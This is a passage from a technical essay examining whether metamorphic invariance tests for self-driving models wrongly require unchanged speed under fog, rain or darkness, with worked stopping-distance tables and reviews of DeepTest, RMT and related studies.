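The claim that weather changes the correct output is mostly false of the founding tests, because they compared only steering and fog doesn't move the road. The argument applies only when someone also requires speed to stay the same, as DeepTest's remark about braking seems to allow. Not all later testers do. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) lists relations that require speed to fall when the weather turns from sunny to rainy or the time changes to night. It requires only steering to stay the same, under changes such as the size of the obstacle the car is avoiding.

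A harder objection is that the tester edited a picture and the weather never changed. The road was dry and the air was clear when the camera took the original, and a filter doesn't alter either. On this reading the edit is an image change, in which only the camera's view is worse, as if the lens had misted over. Under the argument against blanket invariance, it is a scene change, in which fog on the road has changed the visibility and perhaps the grip.

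A misted lens on a clear day and a clean lens in fog could, in principle, produce the same pixels, so the image alone can't show which has occurred. A model that sees only those pixels has to respond to both in the same way. If it holds 90 km/h in the test, where the tester intends only the image to have changed, it will also hold 90 km/h when real fog produces the same picture.

The image-change reading also does less for the invariance relation than it first appears to. A camera that can make out a lorry only at 50 m has the same problem whether the mist is on the lens or on the road. Here is the car from the earlier stopping-distance calculation, travelling at 90 km/h, under four readings of one foggy picture:

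| What the picture shows | Detection range | Braking | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog on a wet road | 50 m | 4 m/s² | slow to about 54 km/h |
| Fog on a dry road | 50 m | 7 m/s² | slow to about 65 km/h |
| Misted lens, dry road, camera only | 50 m | 7 m/s² | slow to about 65 km/h |
| Misted lens, dry road, lidar still reaching 200 m | 200 m | 7 m/s² | keep to 90 km/h |

Only the last row supports requiring the same speed, and it depends on a second sensor that the mist hasn't affected. A camera-only car should slow down under either reading, but how much depends on the reading, because each implies a different assumption about grip.

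Rain that barely obscures the view is a better case for the objection. A tester might draw light streaks over a photograph that leave the car able to detect obstacles at 200 m. The car should drive the same way if the streaks are only a change to the image, but if they represent rain in the scene, the road is wet and the Highway Code advises doubling the gap to the car ahead. The streaks give very little information about grip, so the tester has to decide which change the test represents and write it down. The choice hardly matters for steering, which may be why it never had to be made in the founding papers.

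Simulators can contain the same ambiguity. In CARLA, a widely used open simulator, the settings for rain intensity and for puddles on the road affect only the colour camera, according to the documentation of Scenic, a language for describing driving scenes to a simulator. If a tester turns the rain up to its maximum and changes nothing else, the road looks wet in the camera images but has as much grip as before. A car that then leaves a longer gap is responding to a hazard the simulator doesn't contain, although it can't detect that from the camera.

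The fog DeepTest adds to photographs doesn't thicken with distance, as Zhang and colleagues complained. An even haze lowers the contrast everywhere without setting a distance at which a lorry would disappear. A model that can still pick out the far end of the road through such a haze may be right to hold its speed. So whether added fog changes the correct speed depends on how it limits visibility, and a tester can't judge whether the car should have slowed without knowing how far it can see in the altered picture.

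DeepTest counts a changed output as an error, but some researchers now expect outputs to change on nearly the same pictures. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) put yes-or-no questions about driving to six vision-language models, which take in an image and a question and answer in words. They added fog, rain and snow to clear photographs and asked, for example, whether the driver should turn on the headlights. They treat an unchanged answer as a sign that the model isn't looking at the scene. On average, the models changed their answers in 29.2 percent of pairs of clear and altered photographs, which Gangisetty and colleagues consider too few.

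Their measure has the opposite problem to DeepTest's. It is the share of all pairs in which the answer changes, even though some of the questions ask about things like traffic lights and pedestrians, which don't come and go with the weather. A model that reversed every answer whenever fog appeared would score 100 percent. Neither requiring every output to stay the same nor requiring every output to change can be right.

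### Widening the tolerance

Every practical version of an invariance relation allows some difference between the two outputs, but it measures only the size of that difference, not its direction. A tolerance generous enough to allow correct slowing would therefore also allow an equal increase in speed.

The car travelling at 90 km/h should slow to about 65 km/h when fog on a dry road cuts its view to 50 m. A test that requires unchanged speed can accept this only if its tolerance is at least 25 km/h either way, so it also accepts 115 km/h. At that speed, the car covers about 48 m during a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, has about 2 m left to brake, and hits a lorry stopped 50 m ahead at about 113 km/h. If the road is wet and the right speed is 54 km/h, the tolerance has to be at least 36 km/h, and the test also accepts 126 km/h. At that speed, the car would reach the lorry before it started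 braking.

| Speed in fog | Can it stop within 50 m? | Tolerance of 10 km/h | Tolerance of 25 km/h | Tolerance of 36 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 km/h | yes | alarm | alarm | pass |
| 65 km/h | only if dry | alarm | pass | pass |
| 90 km/h | no | pass | pass | pass |
| 115 km/h | no | alarm | pass | pass |
| 126 km/h | no | alarm | alarm | pass |

A car that keeps the same speed passes in every column, because an invariance relation flags only changes in behaviour, whatever the tolerance. The narrow tolerance does at least catch cars that speed up, but widening it to remove the false alarms means missing those cars too.

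DeepTest's tolerance wouldn't help much here. It is λ times the model's average squared error on unaltered images, so it is wider for less accurate models. Suppose a speed model has an average squared error of 25 in clear weather, which means it is typically off by 5 km/h. At λ = 5, its output may differ from the human driver's recorded speed by about 11 km/h, and at λ = 10, the loosest setting that Tian and colleagues tried, by about 16 km/h. Accepting the drop from 90 to 65 km/h would require a λ of 25, and accepting the drop to 54 km/h would require a λ of about 52. At those settings, the test would also accept five or seven times the model's usual error in steady clear-weather driving.

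A tester could make the band wide below the original speed and narrow above it. That would be sensible, but it would replace the invariance relation with one that specifies a direction of change.

A tolerance does make the relation usable when the correct change is small. The car doing 30 km/h need not slow at all in fog with 50 m visibility, and a band of a few km/h would cover ordinary variation. With a tolerance, the relation fails only when the correct change is larger than the errors the tester wants to catch, as it clearly is in fog at rural speeds.

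### Retraining on the altered images

False alarms waste a developer's time, and training on them can make the car worse. Tian and colleagues showed how such training works, with good results for steering. They made foggy and rainy versions of the images from one of Udacity's recorded drives, then retrained the Epoch model on its original training data plus a random 66 percent of the altered images. They tested it on the remaining altered images and their clear originals.

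| Average squared error | Clear originals | Fog added | Rain added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| After retraining | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The error fell by 44 percent in fog and 46 percent in rain, with no loss on clear images. These figures probably overstate the gain somewhat. Neighbouring frames of a drive look much alike, so a random split puts near-copies of the test images into the training set, and the same filter made the foggy and rainy images in both sets. Oddly, the retrained model also steered better in artificial rain than in clear air, possibly because it had trained on rainy frames from that drive but not on the clear ones. Even so, a model that had steered badly in fog learned to steer about as well there as in clear air, which is the desired result.

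The method works because the human driver's steering angle on the clear road is also the right angle for the foggy copy. This is not true of speed. If the method were applied to speed, each foggy frame would be labelled with the speed at which a person drove the road in sunshine, so a frame recorded at 90 km/h would train the model to drive at 90 km/h in fog. The model's measured error in fog would fall, as Epoch's did, because the test images are labelled with the same wrong speeds. The number of invariance violations would fall too.

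Adding some real foggy driving to the training data would not necessarily correct this. A network trained to minimise squared error tends to predict the average of the labels for images it can't distinguish. Drivers on Interstate 77 in Virginia averaged 107 km/h in clear conditions and 82 km/h in the thickest fog measured. With nine edited frames for every real one, the network would predict about 104 km/h in fog. That is faster than the real drivers went in fog, and they were already driving too fast to stop within the distance they could see.

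This assumes that the network can't distinguish edited fog from real fog. If it can, it might learn to hold its speed in the edited pictures and slow down in the real ones. The retraining would then do little harm, but the test would also be poor evidence of how the network behaves in real fog. Developers also don't have to reuse the old speeds, and the fourth premise is only that training to satisfy the relation *can* teach the wrong behaviour. The risk is greatest when the pipeline that makes the foggy copies also carries over every recorded value, so that nobody decides what the labels should be.

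*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the speeds that the model learns from. In the CARLA simulator, a rule-based teacher with perfect knowledge of the simulated world drives, and a student network learns to imitate it from camera and lidar data. The teacher doesn't need to slow down in the dark, so a student that copies its speed will drive too fast for its own sensors. *LEAD* therefore makes the teacher slow down at night and in heavy rain. It also makes the teacher ignore road users that the student can't see, brake for nearby hazards and allow more room when turning across traffic.

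With the same student design and the same amount of data, the student's driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on a set of 36 routes of about 2 km each. The score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for collisions and other infractions. On much shorter routes, it rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. Nguyen and colleagues made these changes together, so the share of the gain due to the lower speeds is unknown.

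They say they slowed the teacher because the student perceives less reliably in such conditions, and they don't mention grip. If CARLA's rain setting affects only the camera, as Scenic's documentation describes it, they slowed the car for what amounts to a change in the image.

### Excessive invariance in image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers have met a version of this problem. Most of their earlier work on robustness concerned adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the classifier changes its answer. A classifier that makes this mistake is too sensitive. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argued in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that classifiers are also too insensitive, because one can change what an image shows without changing the classifier's answer.

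They built a network that runs backwards as well as forwards. They took the values that determine the network's 1,000 class probabilities from one photograph and all the remaining internal values from another. When they ran the network in reverse on this combination, it produced a picture that looked like the second photograph but had exactly the class probabilities of the first. They obtained similar failures from a standard network by a different method, so the problem wasn't specific to the reversible design.

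Their definitions carry over to driving with little change. They call an alteration a nuisance if the correct answer stays the same and semantic if it changes. Fog is usually a nuisance for the steering angle but often semantic for speed, so a single model may have to ignore the fog in one output and respond to it in another.

Jacobsen (2019) reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that the usual remedy for oversensitivity made insensitivity worse. Classifiers trained to keep their answer under any small change of pixels were more vulnerable to changes of meaning than classifiers without such training. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) explained why in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* and measured the effect on handwritten digits. Changing a few well-chosen pixels can turn a 3 into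 a 5. If training requires the same answer for every image within a certain distance of the 3, and a genuine 5 lies within that distance, the classifier is trained to label that 5 as a 3.

One of the models Tramèr and colleagues tested came with a mathematical proof that, for 87 percent of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 in the brightness of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could alter its correct answer. They used an automatic method to alter 100 digits within that limit and asked people to read them. The model gave the original label for 96 percent of these images, but agreed with the human readers on only 63 percent. On 50 digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand, it agreed with people 12 percent of the time. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed that the answer would stay the same on images where it should have changed.

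An undefended network, trained in the ordinary way, agreed with people on 51 percent of the automatically altered digits that they read as a different number, while five robust models agreed on between 8 and 27 percent. These are deliberately chosen worst cases on small black-and-white digits, which are very different from fog on a motorway, so the percentages don't show how often a driving model would go wrong. But as in the retraining example, the problem is that a rule requires the same output across a range of inputs that includes some where the right answer differs.

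Tramèr and colleagues also proved that no simple choice of distance avoids this problem. Anyone with a distance measure that always placed images with the same correct label closer together than images with different labels could use it to classify every image perfectly, so finding such a measure is as hard as solving the original task. Metamorphic testing has a milder form of the problem. A tester who wants to add only weather that leaves the correct speed unchanged needs to know something about that speed, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. The problem is milder because the tester only needs to know whether the car could still stop, not the exact speed.

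Training models to give the same answer did help when the correct answer really was the same. Shifting or rotating a digit slightly doesn't change which digit it is, and models that also trained on shifted and rotated digits agreed with people more often on the altered images. They still did worse than the undefended network when the permitted pixel changes were large. Retraining Epoch on foggy images with the original steering angles is like training on the shifted digits, but using the original speeds for those images would be like keeping the label 3 on a digit that had become a 5.

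Later work found the problem in larger image models too. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) reports that training a standard photograph classifier to resist small pixel changes made it less sensitive even to changes far larger than any it was trained on. A driving model trained to ignore light haze might likewise become less responsive to dense fog, but nobody in this line of work tested that.

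*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports more encouraging results from training a network on both kinds of altered image, those whose label should stay and those whose label should change. The network became fairly robust to both, but only when it was trained on them together rather than one after the other. People had to label the images because an automatic method from earlier work had mislabelled some of them. The nearest equivalent in driving would be to label each foggy frame with the steering angle from the clear drive and, where reduced visibility requires it, a lower speed.

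## Requiring sameness of some outputs but not others

Testers can treat steering and speed separately in the same way. They keep the invariance relation for outputs whose correct value doesn't depend on the weather and drop it for the others.

Ao and Pan (2021), in *SMET*, wrote different relations for different outputs. They tested three models that predict a steering angle and three that predict a speed. They required the steering angle to stay within 5 degrees of the original when they changed day to night, or a sunny day to a rainy night. Between 13.5 and 17.3 percent of 1,000 image pairs broke the relation for night, and 45.5 to 47.1 percent broke the one for a rainy night. They required the speed to stay within 1 m/s of the original only when they altered the buildings beside the road, not when they added rain or darkness. Between 14 and 20 percent of 1,200 pairs broke that relation.

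Even the relation about buildings is open to question. Buildings can hide side roads, and drivers can infer from them that the road runs through a town, where people usually drive more slowly. Ao and Pan accept that a violation indicates only a suspected fault.

### Which outputs depend on the conditions

In the table below, "same" means that the condition doesn't normally change the correct value, and "changed" means that it normally does. "Depends" means that other facts, given in the last column, determine whether the correct value changes. In the blocked-view condition, a parked van hides part of the road.

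| Output component | Rain | Darkness | Fog | Blocked view | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object class | same | same | same | same | A lorry is still a lorry |
| Object position | same | same | same | same | None of these conditions moves the object |
| Whether the system detects an object | depends | depends | depends | depends | The sensors may no longer be able to make it out |
| Steering at a given place | same | same | same | depends | Weather doesn't bend the road, but the car may move over to see past the van |
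| Path | same | same | same | depends | The lane stays where it is, but the car may move over within it |
| Speed | depends | depends | depends | depends | It depends on the original speed, the grip and the view |
| Gap in seconds to the car ahead | changed | same | depends | same | Wet roads call for a longer gap, and a road in fog may also be wet |
| Sideways clearance | changed | changed | changed | depends | Drivers should leave more room in bad weather and at night; beside a van it depends on the space available |

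The clearance row follows a British rule about overtaking. Under the rule, as quoted in Cycling UK's *Changes to the Highway Code*, drivers should give cyclists, pedestrians and horse riders more space in bad weather and at night.

That rule also creates an exception to the rows for steering and path. A car that gives a cyclist more room in the rain steers differently and takes a different path, so "same" applies to those rows only when there is nobody to overtake. A tester who requires unchanged steering in rain should leave out images with a cyclist or pedestrian close ahead.

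### What an object detector has to keep fixed

In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (2020), Hu, Salay and colleagues proposed a way to write such requirements for perception software. Each requirement specifies a change to the image, the range over which the requirement holds, and whether each output must stay the same or change to match.

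Their example is an object detector that classifies each object and draws a box around it. If a tester shifts an object within the picture, the box must move by the same amount, but its size and the object's class must not change. The detector must also find the same set of objects. If the tester adds visual noise instead, every output must stay the same.

A detector has to tolerate only as much noise as a person could, because beyond some point nobody could find the object. Hu and colleagues estimated limits without asking people, using a formula that predicts whether a person would notice a change. For one street photograph, they estimated that noise would go unnoticed up to a variance of 0.067.

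They then added noise with a variance of only 0.001 and ran the object detector YOLOv4. It mistook a sign for a traffic light and found a car that it had missed in the original photograph. Finding the car was an improvement, but it still broke the relation. The alarm was justified because the detector had been wrong about the original.

The variance limit of 0.067 looks much too high. Noise with a variance of 0.001 could affect the detector only if brightness runs from 0 to 1, because rounding would remove it on the usual scale of 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, a variance of 0.067 typically shifts each pixel by about a quarter of the full range, which anyone would notice.

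Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) later collected answers from about 2,000 people for *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and said whether it showed a car. Each picture had one of eight alterations, including frost, blur and changes in brightness, but not rain or fog. A score from 0 to 1 measured how much each alteration degraded the picture.

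The study separates two requirements that are easy to confuse. The first is that the software be as accurate on altered pictures as on the originals, which a tester can check only with correct labels. The second is that the software give the same answers as long as the alteration stays within a limit. This is an invariance relation, and a tester can check it without labels.

As an image changes, people can start giving different answers well before their accuracy drops. When the experimenters changed the contrast, people's answers began to change at a score of 0.28, but their accuracy held up to 0.77. Presumably some of the new answers were right where the old ones had been wrong, so overall accuracy hardly moved. A tester who requires unchanged answers up to 0.77 would be asking more of the software than people managed.

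These experiments support the "same" entries for object class, at least for cars and for alterations within the limits. They do not test the entries for position, because participants did not have to report where the car was.

### Traffic lights in rain, snow and fog

*TigAug* requires a traffic light detector's output for an altered photograph to match its output for the original when the alteration adds a weather effect (rain, snow, fog or lens flare) or a camera effect (overexposure, underexposure or motion blur). Five other alterations edit the lights themselves, for example by turning red to green, and the output must then change to match the edited lights.

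In practice, *TigAug* compares a detector's accuracy on the original and altered photographs rather than comparing the two outputs directly. It uses the original photograph's labels as the right answers for the altered one. It measures accuracy by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the detector finds the lights, identifies their state correctly and places the boxes accurately.

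The experiments covered four detectors (YOLOv5, YOLOX, Faster R-CNN and SSD) and two collections of photographs, with 36,265 and 10,300 images. All four detectors did worse on every kind of altered image:

| Alteration | Average fall in mAP |
|---|---|
| All twelve alterations | 39.8% |
| Weather effects | 42.6% |
| Fog only | 50.3% |
| Camera effects | 41.8% |
| Motion blur only | 63.5% |
| Edits to the lights | 36.5% |

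Retraining on a mixture of original and altered images raised mAP on the altered test images by 67.5 percent on average, with little change on the originals. On the larger collection, YOLOv5 had scored 0.615 on original images and 0.422 on altered ones. After training on all twelve alterations, it scored 0.608 on the altered images.

Some of the altered images hide the lights completely. Three graduate students inspected the altered images from the larger collection and judged an average of 27.9 percent of them unnatural. The share was at least 32 percent each for snow and fog, and in a large part of those images a person could not see the lights either. A detector that reports no light in such an image breaks the relation, even though the error was unavoidable.

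These unnatural images inflate the measured losses. The original detectors' mAP fell less when the researchers removed them, so the 50.3 percent figure for fog partly reflects an impossible task. A limit based on human vision, like the one Hu and colleagues propose, would have excluded the pictures with invisible lights.

### Objects that fog really hides

A detector that misses an object in fog may be weak, or the picture may not contain enough information. In *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) found a way to distinguish the two. They drove around Switzerland in fog, rain and snow and at night, then drove the same routes on clear days. This gave them 4,006 pictures in these conditions, each paired with a clear one from roughly the same spot.

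Annotators first labelled each difficult picture without seeing the matching clear one, and left blank anything they couldn't identify with certainty. They then filled in blanks and corrected mistakes using the clear picture and the video from the original drive. The video helped with moving objects, because a pedestrian in the fog will not be standing there on the clear day. Wherever a label changed between the two rounds, the difficult picture alone had not been enough for a person to label that part correctly.

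The two rounds correspond to two meanings of "the same objects", those on the road and those visible in the picture. In 50 m of visibility, a lorry 100 m ahead is still on the road but no longer in the picture. A detector could report it from that picture alone only by guessing, so a test that requires the report rewards guessing. A test should therefore require a detection to be kept only if a person could identify the object in the altered picture. If a car also has lidar or radar that can still detect the lorry, the tester can expect more of the whole system than of its camera.

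Hidden objects explain only part of the failure. HRNet, a network that labels every pixel of an image, scored 35.3 out of 100 on these pictures after training on clear-weather ones, and 75.0 after training on pictures taken in difficult conditions. The same design scores 80.4 on a standard set of clear-weather street scenes. The comparison is rough because that set comes from other cities, but training closed most of the gap. A tester who assumed that every object missed in fog was invisible would therefore overlook many real faults.

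### Lane lines under snow

Snow can hide the lane markings without moving the road, but it can also change where cars should drive. Yang and Bos (2026) point out in *Tracking the Invisible* that vehicles carve new paths in snow, which shift the centre of the lane and change its width. Drivers then follow the existing wheel tracks, which offer better traction and reduce sideways slipping in turns, so the right path may not run down the middle of the painted lane.

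Snow can cover lane paint, but the lane hasn't moved, and software can sometimes still locate it. *SnowyLane* (2025) describes a method that detects the posts along a rural road and fits a smooth curve to them. Its dataset has 80,000 synthetic frames with varying amounts of snow. A tester can reasonably require a lane detector to report the same lane with and without snow if posts or other clues remain visible. The tester can reasonably require the same path from a planner only if there are no wheel tracks to follow.

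The snow relation of Zhang and colleagues, which required unchanged steering, caught 141 of 196 crash cases with 72 false alarms. Two other relations in the same study did almost as well. One slightly altered the background, without adding snow, and caught 137 cases with 77 false alarms. The other narrowed the lane and caught 135 with 87 false alarms. Similar results from such different alterations suggest that all three relations mainly measured how sensitive the model was to changes in the image, so the results are weak evidence that snow leaves the correct steering unchanged.

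### Moving over to see past parked cars

When something blocks the car's view, its best path can change even if its lane doesn't. Gilhuly, Sadeghi and Smith (2024), in *Estimating Visibility from Alternate Perspectives for Motion Planning with Occlusions*, built a planner that estimates how much of a hidden area the car would see from each position in its lane and favours the positions with a better view. They tested it in the CARLA simulator on roads with parked cars that might hide pedestrians.

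On average, the car drove 0.8 to 1.0 m from the middle of its lane, towards the centre of the road. This also let it drive faster. On the more crowded roads, with a target speed of 36 km/h, it averaged about 26 km/h. Two earlier planners, which moved over by only 0.1 and 0.3 m, averaged about 23 km/h.

Path and speed are partly interchangeable here. A car can stay in the middle of its lane and slow down more, or move over and slow down less, and both can be correct. Under a relation that requires the same path, the second car would count as faulty. The planning assumed that the surroundings stayed still, so the results don't cover oncoming traffic, which could make moving over unsafe.

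### Steering on a bend taken more slowly

Fog doesn't change a bend's radius, but a car that takes the bend more slowly may not need quite the same steering angle.

In the simple vehicle model that Gilhuly and colleagues use, the car's heading changes at a rate of v·tan(δ)/L, where v is the speed, δ is the angle of the front wheels and L is the distance between the axles. Dividing by v gives the change in heading per metre of road, tan(δ)/L, which does not depend on speed. A car with 2.8 m between its axles therefore needs a front-wheel angle of about 0.8 degrees on a bend with a 200 m radius at any speed.

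Tyres slip sideways a little in a bend, so most cars need slightly more steering to take the same bend faster. Suppose a car needs an extra 2 degrees at the front wheels for each g of sideways acceleration. On the same bend, its front wheels must turn about 1.4 degrees at 90 km/h and 1.0 degrees at 54 km/h. If the steering wheel turns 15 times as far as the front wheels, the difference at the steering wheel is about 6 degrees. A test with a tolerance of 5 degrees at the steering wheel would therefore report a steering fault when the car had correctly slowed down.

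This matters mainly in a simulator, where the car slows down before the bend. In a test on recorded images, the car has the same speed in both versions of the picture. Tests can avoid the problem in either setting by comparing the curvature of the car's path, which DAVE-2 already outputs, instead of the steering angle.

### When one output contains both path and speed

Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) point out in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* that timed waypoints, such as a planned position for every half second, entangle the path with the speed. A tester can't require one to stay the same and let the other change just by choosing which output to compare, because a single output contains both.

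The car is travelling at 90 km/h when fog cuts its view to 50 m. In one plan it holds its speed, and in the other it brakes gently at 3 m/s². Both plans follow the same straight line.

| Time from now | Distance at a steady 90 km/h | Distance when braking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 25 m | 23.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 2 s | 50 m | 44 m | 6 m |
| 3 s | 75 m | 61.5 m | 13.5 m |

After three seconds, the braking car has slowed to about 58 km/h, below the safe speed of 65 km/h on a dry road. A test that compares waypoints by time would still report an error of 13.5 m, even though the paths are identical.

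Setting separate tolerances for differences sideways and along the road helps only a little. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a scoring method from Waymo that compares a planned trajectory with up to three that human raters have scored for the same scene. Three seconds into the trajectory, at speeds of about 40 km/h or more, the method allows a difference of 1 m sideways and 4 m along the road. These limits suit the method's purpose because the raters' trajectories can include one that slows down. But a tolerance of 4 m would still be far too small for a test in which the plans for a clear picture and a foggy one differ by 13.5 m.

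On a bend, the difference in speed also causes a sideways difference. Suppose the car is already in a bend with a 300 m radius. After three seconds at full speed, it is about 9.3 m to the side of its original straight-ahead line. If it brakes, it covers less of the curve and is about 6.3 m to the side. A test that measures sideways distance from the car's starting direction would record a 3 m path error, even though the car follows the same curve in both cases.

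### Comparing positions by distance along the path

The remedy is to compare where each plan puts the car after a given distance instead of after a given time. The tester joins each plan's waypoints into a curve and marks points along it, say every 5 m. The test then compares the two positions at 5 m, at 10 m and so on, up to the length of the shorter plan. In the fog example, the positions match at every point up to 61.5 m, on both the straight road and the bend.

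This works on a planner's existing output and needs no retraining. Joining the waypoints with straight lines adds a small error. At 90 km/h, waypoints half a second apart are 12.5 m apart, and the line between them runs up to about 7 cm inside the 300 m bend.

A developer can also build the separation into the model. Jaeger and colleagues trained one version of their system to predict timed waypoints and another to predict points at fixed distances along the path, with a separate target speed. Their driving scores in CARLA were 49 and 50 out of 100. The second version hit fixed objects less often (0.02 collisions per kilometre against 0.10) but other vehicles slightly more often (0.83 against 0.70). *PlanT 2.0* (2025) compares both designs with a third that predicts 20 evenly spaced path points for steering and eight timed waypoints for speed. With the third design, a tester could require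 the path points to stay the same and leave the timed waypoints free to change.

Comparing plans by distance loses some coverage because it ignores whatever the longer plan does beyond the end of the shorter one. In the fog example, a swerve at 70 m would go unnoticed. If one plan is to stay stationary, there is no path to compare. Jaeger and colleagues met the same problem in driving, because a stopped car's waypoints all fall on one spot and no longer define a steering direction. A tester needs to set a minimum length for the comparison and count shorter plans as untested, not as passes.

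Timing also matters when other road users are moving. A car at a steady 90 km/h reaches a point 50 m ahead in 2 seconds, while the braking car takes about 2.3 seconds. If a cyclist is crossing there, only one of the plans may lead to a collision, even though the two match perfectly when compared by distance.

The comparison also cannot detect a car that drives too fast. On the straight road in fog, plans that slow to 65 km/h, hold 90 km/h or accelerate to 115 km/h trace the same line, so all three pass.

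## Requiring speed and margins to change in a stated direction

A test can catch a car that speeds up in fog, or fails to slow down, only if it measures speed and specifies whether speed should rise or fall. A directional relation replaces "unchanged" with an inequality. If v₁ is the car's speed in the original scene and v₂ is its speed after the tester adds fog, the test requires v₂ < v₁.

A weaker form, v₂ ≤ v₁, only forbids speeding up. Fog never raises the safe speed, so with a small tolerance this form should produce few false alarms. But a car that ignores the fog and holds 90 km/h with 50 m of view also passes. The strict form fails that car, but it also fails one that was already slow enough.

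### From a driver's handbook to a formula

*A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes RMT, a tool that lets testers write such relations in ordinary English. Deng, Zheng and colleagues built it because DeepTest and DeepRoad could only require outputs to stay the same.

One rule comes from German driving advice to "drive more slowly at night because you cannot see as far ahead". The tester rewrites this as an if–then sentence: if the driving time changes to night, then the car should slow down. RMT turns that sentence into a test in four steps.

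1. It splits the sentence into its "if" and "then" halves and works out the grammatical role of each word.
2. It compares the nouns with a fixed list of things that make up a road scene, such as lanes, pedestrians, weather and time of day. The words don't have to match exactly. "Person" counts as "pedestrian", for example, because the two score 0.89 on a measure of similarity in meaning, above the cut-off of 0.75.
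3. It matches the verb in the "if" half with one of three edits: add, remove or replace. "Changes" becomes "replace", so the edit replaces day with night.
4. It matches "slow" in the "then" half with a decrease, which gives the formula x₁ > x₂. Here x₁ is the speed the model predicts for the original image and x₂ the speed for the edited one. If the tester had written "at least 30%", the formula would be (x₁ − x₂)/x₁ ≥ 0.3.

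A neural network then redraws the daytime photograph as a night scene. For other rules that involve adding a pedestrian, RMT pastes in a cut-out and moves it sideways until its lower corner is off the road surface.

The formula x₁ > x₂ gives the direction of the advice but not the reason for it. A driver needs that reason, which is to see far enough ahead, to work out how much to slow down and to tell when there is no need.

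### Three models at night

Deng and colleagues tested three network designs. Epoch is the Udacity contest model that DeepTest had also used. VGG16 and ResNet101 are more complex image-recognition networks that Deng and colleagues adapted to driving. For each design, they trained separate speed and steering networks on A2D2, a set of road images with recorded speeds and steering angles, so each name in the results refers to two networks.

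They held back 942 images for testing, and RMT made 3,846 edited images from them for seven rules. These are the shares of image pairs that broke each rule:

| Edit and requirement | Epoch | VGG16 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a pedestrian at the roadside: slow down | 55.26% | 8.65% | 12.78% |
| Add a pedestrian: slow down by at least 30% | 97.93% | 95.68% | 95.86% |
| Add a pedestrian, then move them closer: slow down, then slow down more | 71.34% | 34.33% | 22.09% |
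| Add a speed limit sign: slow down | 57.41% | 9.18% | 14.82% |
| Change day to night: slow down | 93.10% | 28.98% | 23.99% |
| Remove the lane lines: same steering | 0% | 15.97% | 0% |
| Replace buildings with trees: same steering | 0% to 1.49% | 42.38% | 0% |

The steering rules allowed a difference of 1.39 degrees at the front wheels. At that tolerance, Epoch broke the tree rule in 1.49 percent of pairs, and the 0 percent in its range comes from looser settings. (Another table in the paper gives VGG16's rate on the first pedestrian rule as 86.47 percent, but 46 violations in 532 pairs is 8.65 percent.)

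On ordinary accuracy, the three designs were hard to tell apart. Their average speed errors were 3.09, 3.30 and 3.02, and their average steering errors were all about 2.7 degrees. The night rule separated Epoch from the other two, and demanding a minimum slowdown then separated those two from each other:

| Slowdown demanded at night | Epoch | VGG16 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 93.10% | 28.98% | 23.99% |
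| At least 10% | 99.15% | 68.79% | 26.75% |
| At least 20% | 99.36% | 86.84% | 43.52% |
| At least 30% | 99.36% | 92.46% | 62.42% |
| At least 50% | 99.58% | 95.86% | 78.56% |

ResNet101 slowed by at least 10 percent in 73 percent of pairs, but VGG16 did so in only 31 percent. The two look similar in the first row because even a tiny fall in speed satisfies the plain inequality.

ResNet101 also cut its speed by half or more in about 21 percent of pairs, which is hard to explain as caution. Since about 73 km/h is safe with dipped headlights on a dry road, a car would need to halve its speed only if it had been travelling at 146 km/h or more by day. Some of these large drops may be errors the network made on dark images, yet they pass the test at every setting in the table.

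### Telling an insensitive model from a responsive one

Epoch almost never broke the steering rules but did worst on every speed rule, roughly as one would expect from an insensitive model. A tester who used only invariance relations would have missed this and ranked VGG16 last, even though VGG16 did far better than Epoch on the speed rules. When Deng and colleagues added rain by three methods and required unchanged steering, VGG16 failed in 53 to 58 percent of pairs, Epoch in at most 2.1 percent and ResNet101 in at most 0.2 percent.

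Insensitivity could explain Epoch's results for the added pedestrian and the sign, but probably not its result at night. If a model is insensitive to an added pedestrian, its predicted speed will still change very slightly because some pixels have changed, and about half of those changes will be upward. It should therefore break the strict rule about half the time, and Epoch broke it 55 percent of the time for the pedestrian and 57 percent for the sign. At night Epoch broke the rule 93 percent of the time, so it must have predicted a higher speed for most of the night images, unless it gave exactly the same speed for two very different pictures. It therefore probably did respond to darkness, but by raising its predicted speed when it should have lowered it.

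The rule with the approaching pedestrian is harder to pass by luck, because three speeds that vary at random fall in the required order only one time in six, compared with one time in two for two speeds.

ResNet101 did comparatively well on both kinds of rule, which suggests that steady steering and slowing down at night are compatible. But separate networks produced the speed and the steering, so no single network had to produce steering that was unaffected by trees and a speed that responded to darkness. ResNet101's steering network may also have been insensitive, since even at the strictest setting, removing the lane lines changed its steering enough to count in only about one pair out of 476. Its average error of 2.73 degrees is more than three times the 0.8 degrees of steering that a bend with a 200 m radius requires, so a network that steered almost straight ahead might have scored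 about as well on gentle roads.

A tester could check this by mirroring each image, which should reverse the steering. None of the seven rules requires the steering to change.

### What 64 drivers thought of the violations

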